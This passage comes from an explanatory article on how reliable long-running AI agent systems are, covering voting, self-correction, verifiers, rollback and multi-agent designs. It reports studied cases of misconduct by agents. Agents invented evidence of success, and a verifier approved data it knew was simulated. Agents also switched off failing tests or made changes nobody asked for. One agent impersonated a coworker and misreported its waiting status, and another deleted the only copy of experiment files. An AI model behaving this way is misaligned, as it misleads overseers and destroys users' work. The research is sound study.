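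Voting fails when errors are correlated. The separate calls for a step share a model and a prompt, so if the model usually misreads that prompt, most of the votes will be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues looked for such steps beforehand by running the same 10,000 random moves twice. No move went wrong both times, which suggests that a handful of hard moves did not cause most of the errors. But 10,000 moves are less than 1% of the task, so the test would probably have missed a single move that the model usually gets wrong.

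The full run did contain a difficult step, number 10,241, where the program needed 18 votes. Disk 2 was on top of the third peg, but in some answers the model mistook the bottom disk of that peg, number 14, for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. Some of these answers put disk 13 at the top of the peg's list and others put it at the bottom, which split the votes for this mistake between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew extra votes afterwards.

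The researchers also counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If every move were equally difficult, there should have been at most one or two. They found many more when a lenient program repaired badly formatted answers and accepted long ones. Discarding such answers removed some of these shared errors, and the researchers think that helped more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

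A different puzzle shows how much the success of voting depends on the moves being equally difficult. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, in which *n* red pieces on the left of a row must swap places with *n* blue pieces on the right, with one empty cell between them. A piece can only move forward, either into the empty cell next to it or by jumping over one piece of the other colour. The swap takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces on each side. As in MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy and each call made one move.

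| Model and pieces per side | One call per move | With voting (*k* = 3) | With lookahead (LEAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 52% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With 11 pieces per side, o4-mini finished 14% of its runs without voting. If its errors were spread evenly over the 143 moves, it would get 98.6% of moves right, and requiring a lead of three votes would raise the success rate above 99.9%. It finished only 76% of its runs with voting, so the errors must have been concentrated on a few moves. Puzzle length does not explain the pattern either, because GPT-5.2 did much better with 14 and 16 pieces per side than with 13 and 15.

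Most of the errors came after the model had chosen the right move, when it wrote out the new board. On hard moves, o4-mini tended to leave out one red piece from a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one. The researchers took two of o4-mini's hardest moves, asked the model for each one 50 times, and got only two different answers per move. All the wrong votes on a move went to the same answer, which is the worst case the formula assumes.

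An ordinary program could have updated the board without error. It could also have counted the pieces and rejected any board with the wrong number, much as MAKER rejects a position with a missing disk, though this check requires knowing the correct number. Pushkin and Abbé gave their voting baseline no such rule, so their results do not show how the complete MAKER system would do on this puzzle. They doubt that discarding suspicious answers would catch systematic errors in general, since a model can be wrong without any sign of confusion.

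### Looking a few moves ahead

Pushkin and Abbé wanted to recover some of these moves without a check written for the puzzle. A call that produces only one move, with no information about what follows, cannot detect that the move leads to trouble. Their method, also called LEAD, therefore sometimes asks the model for eight moves at a time.

The program first prompts the model several times for the next move alone and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they differ, the program requests eight-move sequences that start from the current board and from the boards one or more moves earlier. It discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then counts each remaining sequence's answer for the current move as a vote until one answer leads by three. A mistake may produce a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect while it is still writing the sequence. Starting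 earlier also helped GPT-5.2, which was unreliable on its hardest move with 15 pieces per side when a call began there, but predicted it correctly in sequences that began earlier.

In every case in the table, LEAD did at least as well as voting on single moves, and often far better. Other lookahead settings gave somewhat different figures, such as 56% and 76% for o4-mini with 12 and 13 pieces per side. Longer sequences made o4-mini slightly worse at easy moves, which is a reason to use them only when the first answers disagree. But if the first answers all agree on the same wrong move, the program makes it. LEAD can prevent errors but not undo them, so later sequences have to be consistent with that move.

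In the same experiments, dividing the work as finely as possible made GPT-5.2 less successful on the larger boards. It did worse with one move per call than when it could make as many moves as it liked before the program restarted it from the latest board. With more moves per call, it could start from an easy position and have made several correct moves by the time it reached the hard ones. Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula does not account for this, because it assumes that accuracy on a move does not depend on how many moves the model makes per call.

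### Do different voters help?

The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. The result therefore depends partly on how often wrong answers agree, which Althoubi (2026) measured in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The models included two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning, so he could change only whether the model reasoned. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the larger Qwen3 model to the same problem matched 30% of the time without reasoning and 49% with it. Agreement among wrong answers rose in all ten of his comparisons.

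Reasoning also had a benefit that roughly cancelled this effect. Averaged over the comparisons, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% when reasoning was on. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat a plain majority vote once he had corrected for the number of comparisons.

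More votes from the same source soon stop adding information. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the effective number of votes among *N* attempts as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than about 3.3. On hard questions, more votes can make the result worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that taking the majority of 64 answers instead of a single answer lowered small models' chance of being right on most problems in a difficult science test. Two signals that take little compute did not predict which problems these were.

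Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for different voters, so that a peculiarity of one wording can't mislead them all. *Model Capability Dominates* concludes that a more ambitious version does not work for competition mathematics. In that version, voters received different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Rewording might still help with slips like the misread peg, where the model can do the step but a particular input confuses it.

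Another option is to let different models vote. On Checkers Jumping, the hard moves differed a lot between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggested mixing them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a multiple-choice test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the shortfall. But a tempting wrong option is the same for every model, whereas losing a piece from a long row seems to depend on the model. Mixing models may therefore help more with slips of that kind than with misunderstandings.

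### From puzzles to the billing program

Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program can solve Towers of Hanoi without errors, and that language models can write that program. They used the puzzle to study how errors accumulate, because it can be made as long as they like and has a known right answer at every step. The puzzle suits that purpose. But the prompt already contains a complete algorithm, so the run shows that a chain of calls can carry out a known procedure with great accuracy. It does not show whether the calls could have found the procedure. The researchers make this distinction themselves, between execution and what they call insight.

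They also tried a more general version on multiplication. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones and propose a way to combine the results, some solve the smallest parts, and others vote on both the splits and the solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. The agents had to find the decomposition themselves, which matters more here than the multiplication, since a calculator can do that. Cognizant, whose laboratory built MAKER, recommends such designs for business systems in *beyond big models the future of ai is collaborative* and cites the Hanoi run in support. Evidence from business work would be more useful, because a puzzle has several properties that most jobs lack.

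One condition is that the steps are known in advance. In the port from Python to Go, the planner can list 120 modules, but nobody can list the thousands of rounds inside them, because what an agent does next depends on what it finds in the code. Meyerson and colleagues take the steps as given and leave open the question of how best to divide a task into steps.

Each step must also pass on everything that later steps need, in a form small enough for one prompt. In Towers of Hanoi this is only twenty numbers and the previous move, while in the port it is the old program, the new code so far and all the decisions behind that code. A 30,000-token brief may be enough for porting the tax module. But an agent porting the discount module needs to know that the old invoice module rounds at the end, and the brief will probably omit this unless its writer had it in mind.

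The program that counts the votes has to recognise when two answers are equivalent, but two good Go versions of the tax module will almost never match character for character. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge equivalence, but that model would also make errors. For code, it is better to run all the candidates on the same 10,000 orders and group them by the invoices they produce. The port also has the old program's invoices, so it can compare each candidate with the right result, which is testing rather than voting. Whole runs are harder to compare than modules. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) has a model merge several long runs and instructs it to rely on what the tools returned, because agreement among the runs is not enough.

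Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. This probably holds for most of the port, such as translating a loop or calling a function with the right arguments. It fails for rounding money, because the notes lead most workers to round too early. If one worker in ten kept the fractions of a cent, a vote with *k* = 3 would choose the right version about once in 700 attempts.

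The workers' errors would also not be independent, since all the workers would read the same notes. If the notes caused a misunderstanding, drawing more votes would repeat it, and using a different model might too.

Some parts of the port would suit the method much better. Suppose the old program contains 2,000 free-text error messages, and the new one needs each assigned to one of 30 codes. A short program could not easily do this sorting. A model call needs only one message and the list of codes, and it returns a single code that a program can compare with other answers. If calls pick the right code 99% of the time, one call per message will misclassify about 20 messages. Repeating the call until one code leads by three votes would make even one mistake unlikely, apart from the messages that the model misunderstands every time.

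## Can agents find and repair their own mistakes?

Voting can keep some errors out of the work, but it does not fix errors that are already there. Agents that work for days will make such errors, and repairing one takes four steps. In the port of the billing program, an agent first has to notice that something is wrong, for example because an invoice is off by a cent. It then has to find the cause, a discount module that rounds too early. Next, it has to undo the effects by rewriting that module and any others that rely on the rounded amounts. Finally, it has to correct the note about whole cents that misled the worker, so that the mistake does not return.

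An agent can be good at finding its mistakes but bad at repairing them, or the reverse. How well it does either depends a lot on whether it can only reread its own answer or also gets outside evidence, such as a failed test, a tool's output or an independent judge's opinion.

### Rereading an answer

In 2023 several papers reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on an answer key, which is not available in real work. In the earlier experiments, a program checked each answer against the key and stopped the review as soon as the model was right. With the key, GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without it, the score fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

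The effect was larger on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3.5 initially scored 75.8%. One round of review without the answer key cut its score to 38.1%, while up to two rounds with the key raised it to 89.7%. The gain with the key is weak evidence of self-correction because random guessing could produce most of it. Each question has five options, so a model that was told only that its answer was wrong, and then tried up to two of the other four at random, would have scored about 88%.

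Every model that Huang and colleagues tested scored lower after reviewing its own answers twice without outside help. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers to the mathematics problems, and more of its changes made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Being asked to look for problems may also have led the models to change correct answers.

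Another apparent gain came from a poor first prompt. The task was to write a text containing certain concepts, and the review prompt gave clearer instructions than the original one. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1. They also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. After two rounds, the copies solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among the same number of answers.

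*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research up to May 2024. The researchers found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can split an answer into parts and check them one by one. Self-correction also worked well when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running its code, or when developers had trained it to correct itself using large amounts of data. The researchers considered producing correct feedback to be the bottleneck.

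### Does it matter whose mistake it is?

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it doesn't apply the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by placing the same wrong statement either in a message attributed to the user or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model then continued from there.

Tsui's "blind spot" is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when errors seem to be its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were often capable of correcting the mistake.

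Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with their own errors. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases where an error was planted in its own reply. Adding "Wait" raised that to 79.3%, and turning reasoning on raised it to 89.4%.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In the usual collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models that practised checking their own solutions became better at detecting and correcting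 errors while they reasoned. The poor results of 2023 therefore don't apply to every later model, but they are still a reason not to expect much from a review prompt alone.

Planted errors are also easier to correct than the errors models really make. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes as if they came from the user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In a bureaucracy that uses one model for every role, a reviewer is in the same position. It reads the worker's file as somebody else's text, which should remove the blind spot, but at the rates in this test it would still miss about nine in ten of the errors that the same model had let through as a worker. Those tests covered mathematics and factual questions, and a reviewer that can run the code has much more evidence to use.

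### What happens after an agent goes wrong

Agents working on software regularly get outside evidence of their mistakes, because commands fail and programs crash. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use this evidence in 1,794 runs on 89 tasks in a command-line terminal. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. A language model drafted labels for the runs, and two people checked each run and decided the final labels.

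Agents overcame at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. Agents acted on at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs. This does not prove that acting on the signals caused the success, since simple errors may both produce clearer signals and be easier to repair.

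Failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the decisive error occurred at a median of step 7. The error typically became visible around step 16. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into the folder that held a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository.

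Agents often noticed a problem without finding its cause. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after recovery had become impossible. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, against 12 for failed attempts, so a scaffold could make the agent diagnose the problem again when a repair takes too long. In 26% of failed runs, the agent eventually invented evidence of success.

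In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, terminal work and bioinformatics. After its first mistake, an agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, its later reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

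The software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, yet solved the task 72% of the time. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software-engineering agents' higher success rate to tests and error messages, which can catch a mistake and confirm that a repair worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from this feedback.

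A second model that is given the whole run often fails to find the error. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in runs that human annotators had already labelled. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 1,900 of the labelled runs did better than the large models.

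The small model also improved results when it chose among several complete runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, success rose from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2% for the best-rated of five. The gain on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0% with about three runs per task. This method selects a good run but doesn't repair mistakes, so using it on a three-day port would require running the whole port several times.

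### Evidence that no agent used

The same problem appears when several agents work together. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, this fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through.

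In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, though in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

An agent, tool or verifier flagged some deviation in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan. No response completely removed the faulty belief or data, and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the problem, so the problem came back in a different form. In the port, a new worker given the same misleading note would probably round too early again.

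No response removed the fault, but a completely successful repair could not have counted, because the sample contained only failed runs and the method recorded only faults that led to the failure. In some of these runs, agents repaired an earlier error before a different one caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues' finding that 71% of successful runs included a recovery gives a better idea of what agents can do.

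The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the study did not measure its agreement with human annotators on the same records. For the 88 runs that already had human labels of the decisive mistake, the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the label 59% of the time. Most runs used older systems and were far shorter than days of work, with a median of 33 steps for one of the two main systems and 9 for the other.

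Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence might have caught the fault in 74% of runs, and that a fixed statement of the task and its limits might have caught it in 67%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have followed the same faulty text again. Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, so the figures are opinions about what might have worked.

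### What a verifier adds

An imperfect verifier can still help a great deal. Suppose a worker gets 10% of its units of work wrong. A verifier catches 80% of the errors and mistakenly rejects 5% of the good units, and the worker redoes whatever the verifier rejects. Out of 100 attempts, 90 are good and the verifier accepts 85.5 of them. It also accepts 2 of the 10 bad ones. The share of accepted units that are wrong is therefore 2 / 87.5, or 2.3%. In general, with error rate *e*, catch rate *c* and false-rejection rate *f*, it is

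*e*(1 − *c*) / (*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*))

If errors are independent, the verifier raises the chance that 30 units are all correct from 0.9³⁰, about 4%, to 0.977³⁰, about 50%. This adds little work, since 30 accepted units need only about 34 attempts. But the chance that all 120 modules of the port are correct would be only 6%. A second verifier of the same quality would raise it to 55% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's.

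The calculation depends heavily on independence:

| Arrangement | Accepted units that are wrong | Chance that 30 units are all correct |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 10% | 4% |
| One verifier, independent errors | 2.3% | 50% |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 0.5% | 86% |
| One verifier that shares many of the worker's misunderstandings and catches only 50% of errors | 5.5% | 18% |
| One verifier, but the worker fails on the same units every time | 10% | 4% |

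In the last case, one unit in ten is too hard for the worker, and every attempt at it is wrong. The verifier still catches 80% of these attempts, but the loop continues until the verifier misses one, which takes five attempts on average. Stopping after three attempts and calling a person would help. About half of the hard units would then reach the person and half would slip through, which gives a 22% chance that the agents accept nothing wrong in 30 units. But a person would have to step in for one or two units in a typical run. A test that always gives the same verdict might instead reject the hard units for ever.

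When one model checks another, both may share the same misunderstanding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models from different developers, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Using another company's model as the reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check. Comparing the ported program's invoices with the old program's is safer, because the old program's output doesn't depend on the agents' notes.

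The music-streaming company Spotify has published some results from using verifiers in production. Its *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes replacing the scripts that made routine changes across its many programs with an agent that follows a written prompt. Spotify kept the same steps for reviewing and merging the proposed code changes, which are called pull requests (PRs).

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes how the company checks its agents' changes. Ordinary programs format, build and test the changed code, and return only the most relevant error messages to avoid filling the agent's context window. If one of these checks fails, the scaffold does not open a pull request. After these checks, a language model compares the change with the original prompt. Spotify added this judge because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as reorganising code or switching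 off unreliable tests. The company worries most about changes that pass every automatic test but do the wrong thing, since reviewers can easily miss them among thousands of changes.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected its course in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight without an acceptable change. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how often it was right. A judge with the catch and false-rejection rates in the example above would reject a quarter of sessions if 27% of the changes were bad. A worse judge, which caught 70% of bad changes and wrongly rejected 20% of good ones, would reject the same share if only 10% were bad. Spotify writes that agents without these feedback loops often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no figures for this.

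### What rollback cannot undo

Once an agent knows what went wrong, it still has to undo the damage. Many scaffolds save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, and can later return to one, which is called rollback. Rollback works well for a file that a worker has just spoiled, but it gets harder once other workers have built on the file, because restoring it may leave their work relying on code that no longer exists. *DART* (2026), a recovery method for agents that use tools, therefore does not roll back a single part of the work if a later, finished part has already used its output.

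Rollback also doesn't undo an agent's changes to the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name. In one of the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent freed disk space by deleting the only copy of a long experiment's files, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved. Restoring a checkpoint could not have recovered those files unless the checkpoint included them.

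Rollback can make matters worse when payments are involved. Suppose an agent refunds a customer and its program crashes before saving a record of the refund. The scaffold restores the checkpoint from just before the refund, and the agent, with no record of the refund, issues it again. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching a unique key to each request so that the payment service can ignore a repeat. But an agent writes its request again after the restart and may give it a new key, which makes it look like a different payment.

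*ACRFence* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent running on Qwen3-32B repeated an irreversible action in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The researchers had placed the checkpoint immediately before the action, so the trials show how the failure happens but don't measure how common it is. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties an agent's checkpoints to everything the agent has done in outside services. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works, of which only 27 offer any form of rollback.

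A scaffold can prevent the duplicate payment by keeping a log of outside actions that rollback does not erase. If the restored agent tries to pay again, the scaffold returns the recorded result without contacting the payment service. If the first payment was itself a mistake, the log can't cancel it, and the company would have to ask for the money back. A wrong email would need a correction, and the recipient may already have acted on it. Holding such actions back until the checks have passed is safer. During the port, the agents can work on copies of the code and database, so rollback can undo nearly everything they do. Once the new program sends invoices to customers, fixing a rounding mistake requires refunds and apologies as well as a corrected module.

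## Does dividing the work among roles make it more reliable?

The billing company could give the whole port to one agent instead of an office of agents. That agent might notice how the discount and invoice modules depend on each other, but its context window would soon fill up. Dividing the work leaves each agent with less to keep in its context window and lets several agents work at once, but information can get lost when they hand work over.

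### How information moves between agents

A single agent keeps one history, so each step can use whatever the earlier steps found, at least until compaction.

Independent agents work in parallel and exchange no messages. A program or a final model call combines their results, as in MAKER's votes on single moves. One agent's mistake can't mislead another, but incompatible assumptions between agents go unnoticed.

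Workers under an orchestrator exchange messages only with the orchestrator. Suppose the worker on the invoice module finds that the old program rounds at the end. The worker on the discount module learns this only if the first worker reports it and the orchestrator repeats it in the next brief.

Peers write to each other directly or through a shared file. One agent could tell all the others about the rounding at once, but every message takes up space in the context window of each agent that reads it. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 among three agents to 190 among twenty.

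Large jobs may need layers. A chief planner divides the port into areas such as tax and discounts, a planner for each area divides it into modules, and workers translate the modules. A fact then passes through four handovers to get from a worker in one area to a worker in another. If each handover preserved it 90% of the time, it would arrive 66% of the time, compared with 81% under a single orchestrator.

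### When is a role more than a job title?

Telling an agent in its prompt that it is the chief engineer gives it no new information. It has the same model, tools and text as an agent without a title. A description of its duties may help it concentrate on part of the job, but nothing stops it from doing something else.

A role makes more difference when the scaffold gives the agent in that role different tools, context or authority. In the port, a worker without permission to alter the database can't add a column to it, even when it is stuck. A reviewer that never sees the progress notes can't be misled by their remark about whole cents.

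Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes seven agents that write documents together under restrictions of this kind. One agent, the Checker, compares the claims in a draft with the source material. Another, the Critic, judges the draft without the sources, which the database blocks it from reading. Because the Critic can't use the sources to fill a gap in the draft, it is better placed to notice the gap. The evidence consists of case studies, which illustrate the design more than they test it, and the system itself wrote the paper's text under Waites's direction.

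In *LAMAS*, Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues propose separating a position more strictly from the language model that fills it. Each position has fixed permissions and obligations, which a supervising agent enforces. A developer could then replace the model without changing the position.

### Research that splits into separate questions

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a use well suited to dividing the work, in which an orchestrator plans the research and its subagents search in parallel.

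The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives an example of a task that suits subagents, naming every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A single agent would look up the 65 companies one after another and run out of context window before finishing. Subagents can take a few companies each, because no company's board depends on another's.

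On an internal test at Anthropic, a team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, so a score of 40%, for example, would rise to 76%. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents used about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent.

Part of the gain probably came from the extra tokens. Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a web-browsing benchmark, and it did not report how a single agent would have done with four times its usual token budget. But a single agent might be unable to use that many tokens well, because its context window would fill up. Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that running several prompts in parallel was worth the complication, wrote that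 Anthropic's account had changed his mind.

Anthropic was more cautious about programming. Fewer parts of a programming task can run in parallel, and the agents need to share more context.

### When agents write parts of one program

In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in a post called *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that every action contains unstated decisions. In its example, an orchestrator splits the work of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both subagents the original request doesn't solve the problem, because neither sees the choices the other is making.

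In a post, Cognition recommended a single agent that works through the task in order, with another model to condense the history when it gets too long. Cognition based this on reasoning and experience instead of measurements, but its argument is consistent with the rounding mistake in the port.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared the work. Diyi Yang, the senior author of the research, concludes that the bottleneck is social intelligence rather than coding skill. But a pair of agents has no manager to settle disagreements, so the result may not apply to a team with an orchestrator.

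Cursor, which makes a code editor, tried both flat and layered teams of agents for long programming projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's first design, in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. To change the file, an agent had to hold a lock, which only one agent could have at a time. Agents kept locks too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

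Cursor then removed the locks. Agents could read the file at any time, and the program rejected an edit if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents now tended to make small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

The next design had planners and workers. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and they could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle began with a fresh context. Cursor writes that this design solved most of the coordination problems. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but removed it because it delayed more work than it helped.

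This is a company's account of its own system, without a controlled comparison. The two failures of the flat team also had different causes. An ordinary program that hands out tasks and releases forgotten locks could have fixed the first. Fixing the second required an agent with the authority to decide that a hard task must be done, which the planners had.

An orchestrator doesn't prevent every failure of this kind. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, read records of failed runs from several popular multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure in three classes:

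| Class | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | An agent ignores the task or its role, repeats steps, or doesn't know when to stop | About 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores what another agent wrote, or guesses instead of asking | About 37% |
| Verification | The system stops too early, or nobody checks the result properly | About 21% |

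The shares differ by some percentage points between versions of the paper. They also don't measure how many failures were caused by dividing the work, because there was no single agent doing the same tasks for comparison. A lone agent can also repeat steps, forget when to stop or skip a check. Most failures in the second class require a second agent, so they give a better idea of the harm dividing the work can do.

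### Five arrangements on the same tasks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements with the same prompts and tools: a single agent, three independent agents, an orchestrator with three subagents, three peers that debated in rounds, and a hybrid in which the orchestrator's subagents could also write to each other. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, so the study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark.

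The table gives results for five of the benchmarks. The last three columns show how much higher or lower a team's success rate was, relative to a single agent's.

| Task | Success of one agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −3% | −5% |
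| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The sixth benchmark consists of command-line tasks. A single agent succeeded in 34% of cases, independent agents in 35% and an orchestrated team in 28%. Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

The financial questions are easy to split up. One subagent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third could assess the effects on its operations, while a single agent searched one source after another and covered less. Agents working under an orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, but independent agents that never exchanged messages reached about 55%. About 70% of the gain therefore didn't depend on coordination.

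In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the crafting grid and made the wall. In the multi-agent version, the orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent and told another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages among the agents used up effort needed for the task.

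Most modules of the port are like the separate financial questions, while the rounding of money is more like the Minecraft tasks.

### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues write that they gave every arrangement the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. Other figures in the paper don't fit this. The listed settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, three peers 27 steps between them, and three subagents under an orchestrator 45, not counting the orchestrator's own. The orchestrated teams also had almost the same success rate as the single agent but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would be impossible if they had used the same number of tokens.

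If the budgets were unequal, the teams had the advantage, which would make their losses on the Minecraft tasks more convincing. Their gains on financial analysis would be less convincing, because a single agent with 45 steps might have searched more sources.

The runs were also very short. A single agent took about seven turns on average, so the study hardly tested whether dividing the work helps when one agent's context window fills up. The researchers list long-running tasks as a gap in their evidence. Agents in a team had the same tools and usually the same model, with different role prompts, so the study provides little evidence about what real specialists could add.

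### How errors spread

The same study measured errors in each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor | Coordination failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | Not applicable |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 0% |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 3.2% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 12.4% |

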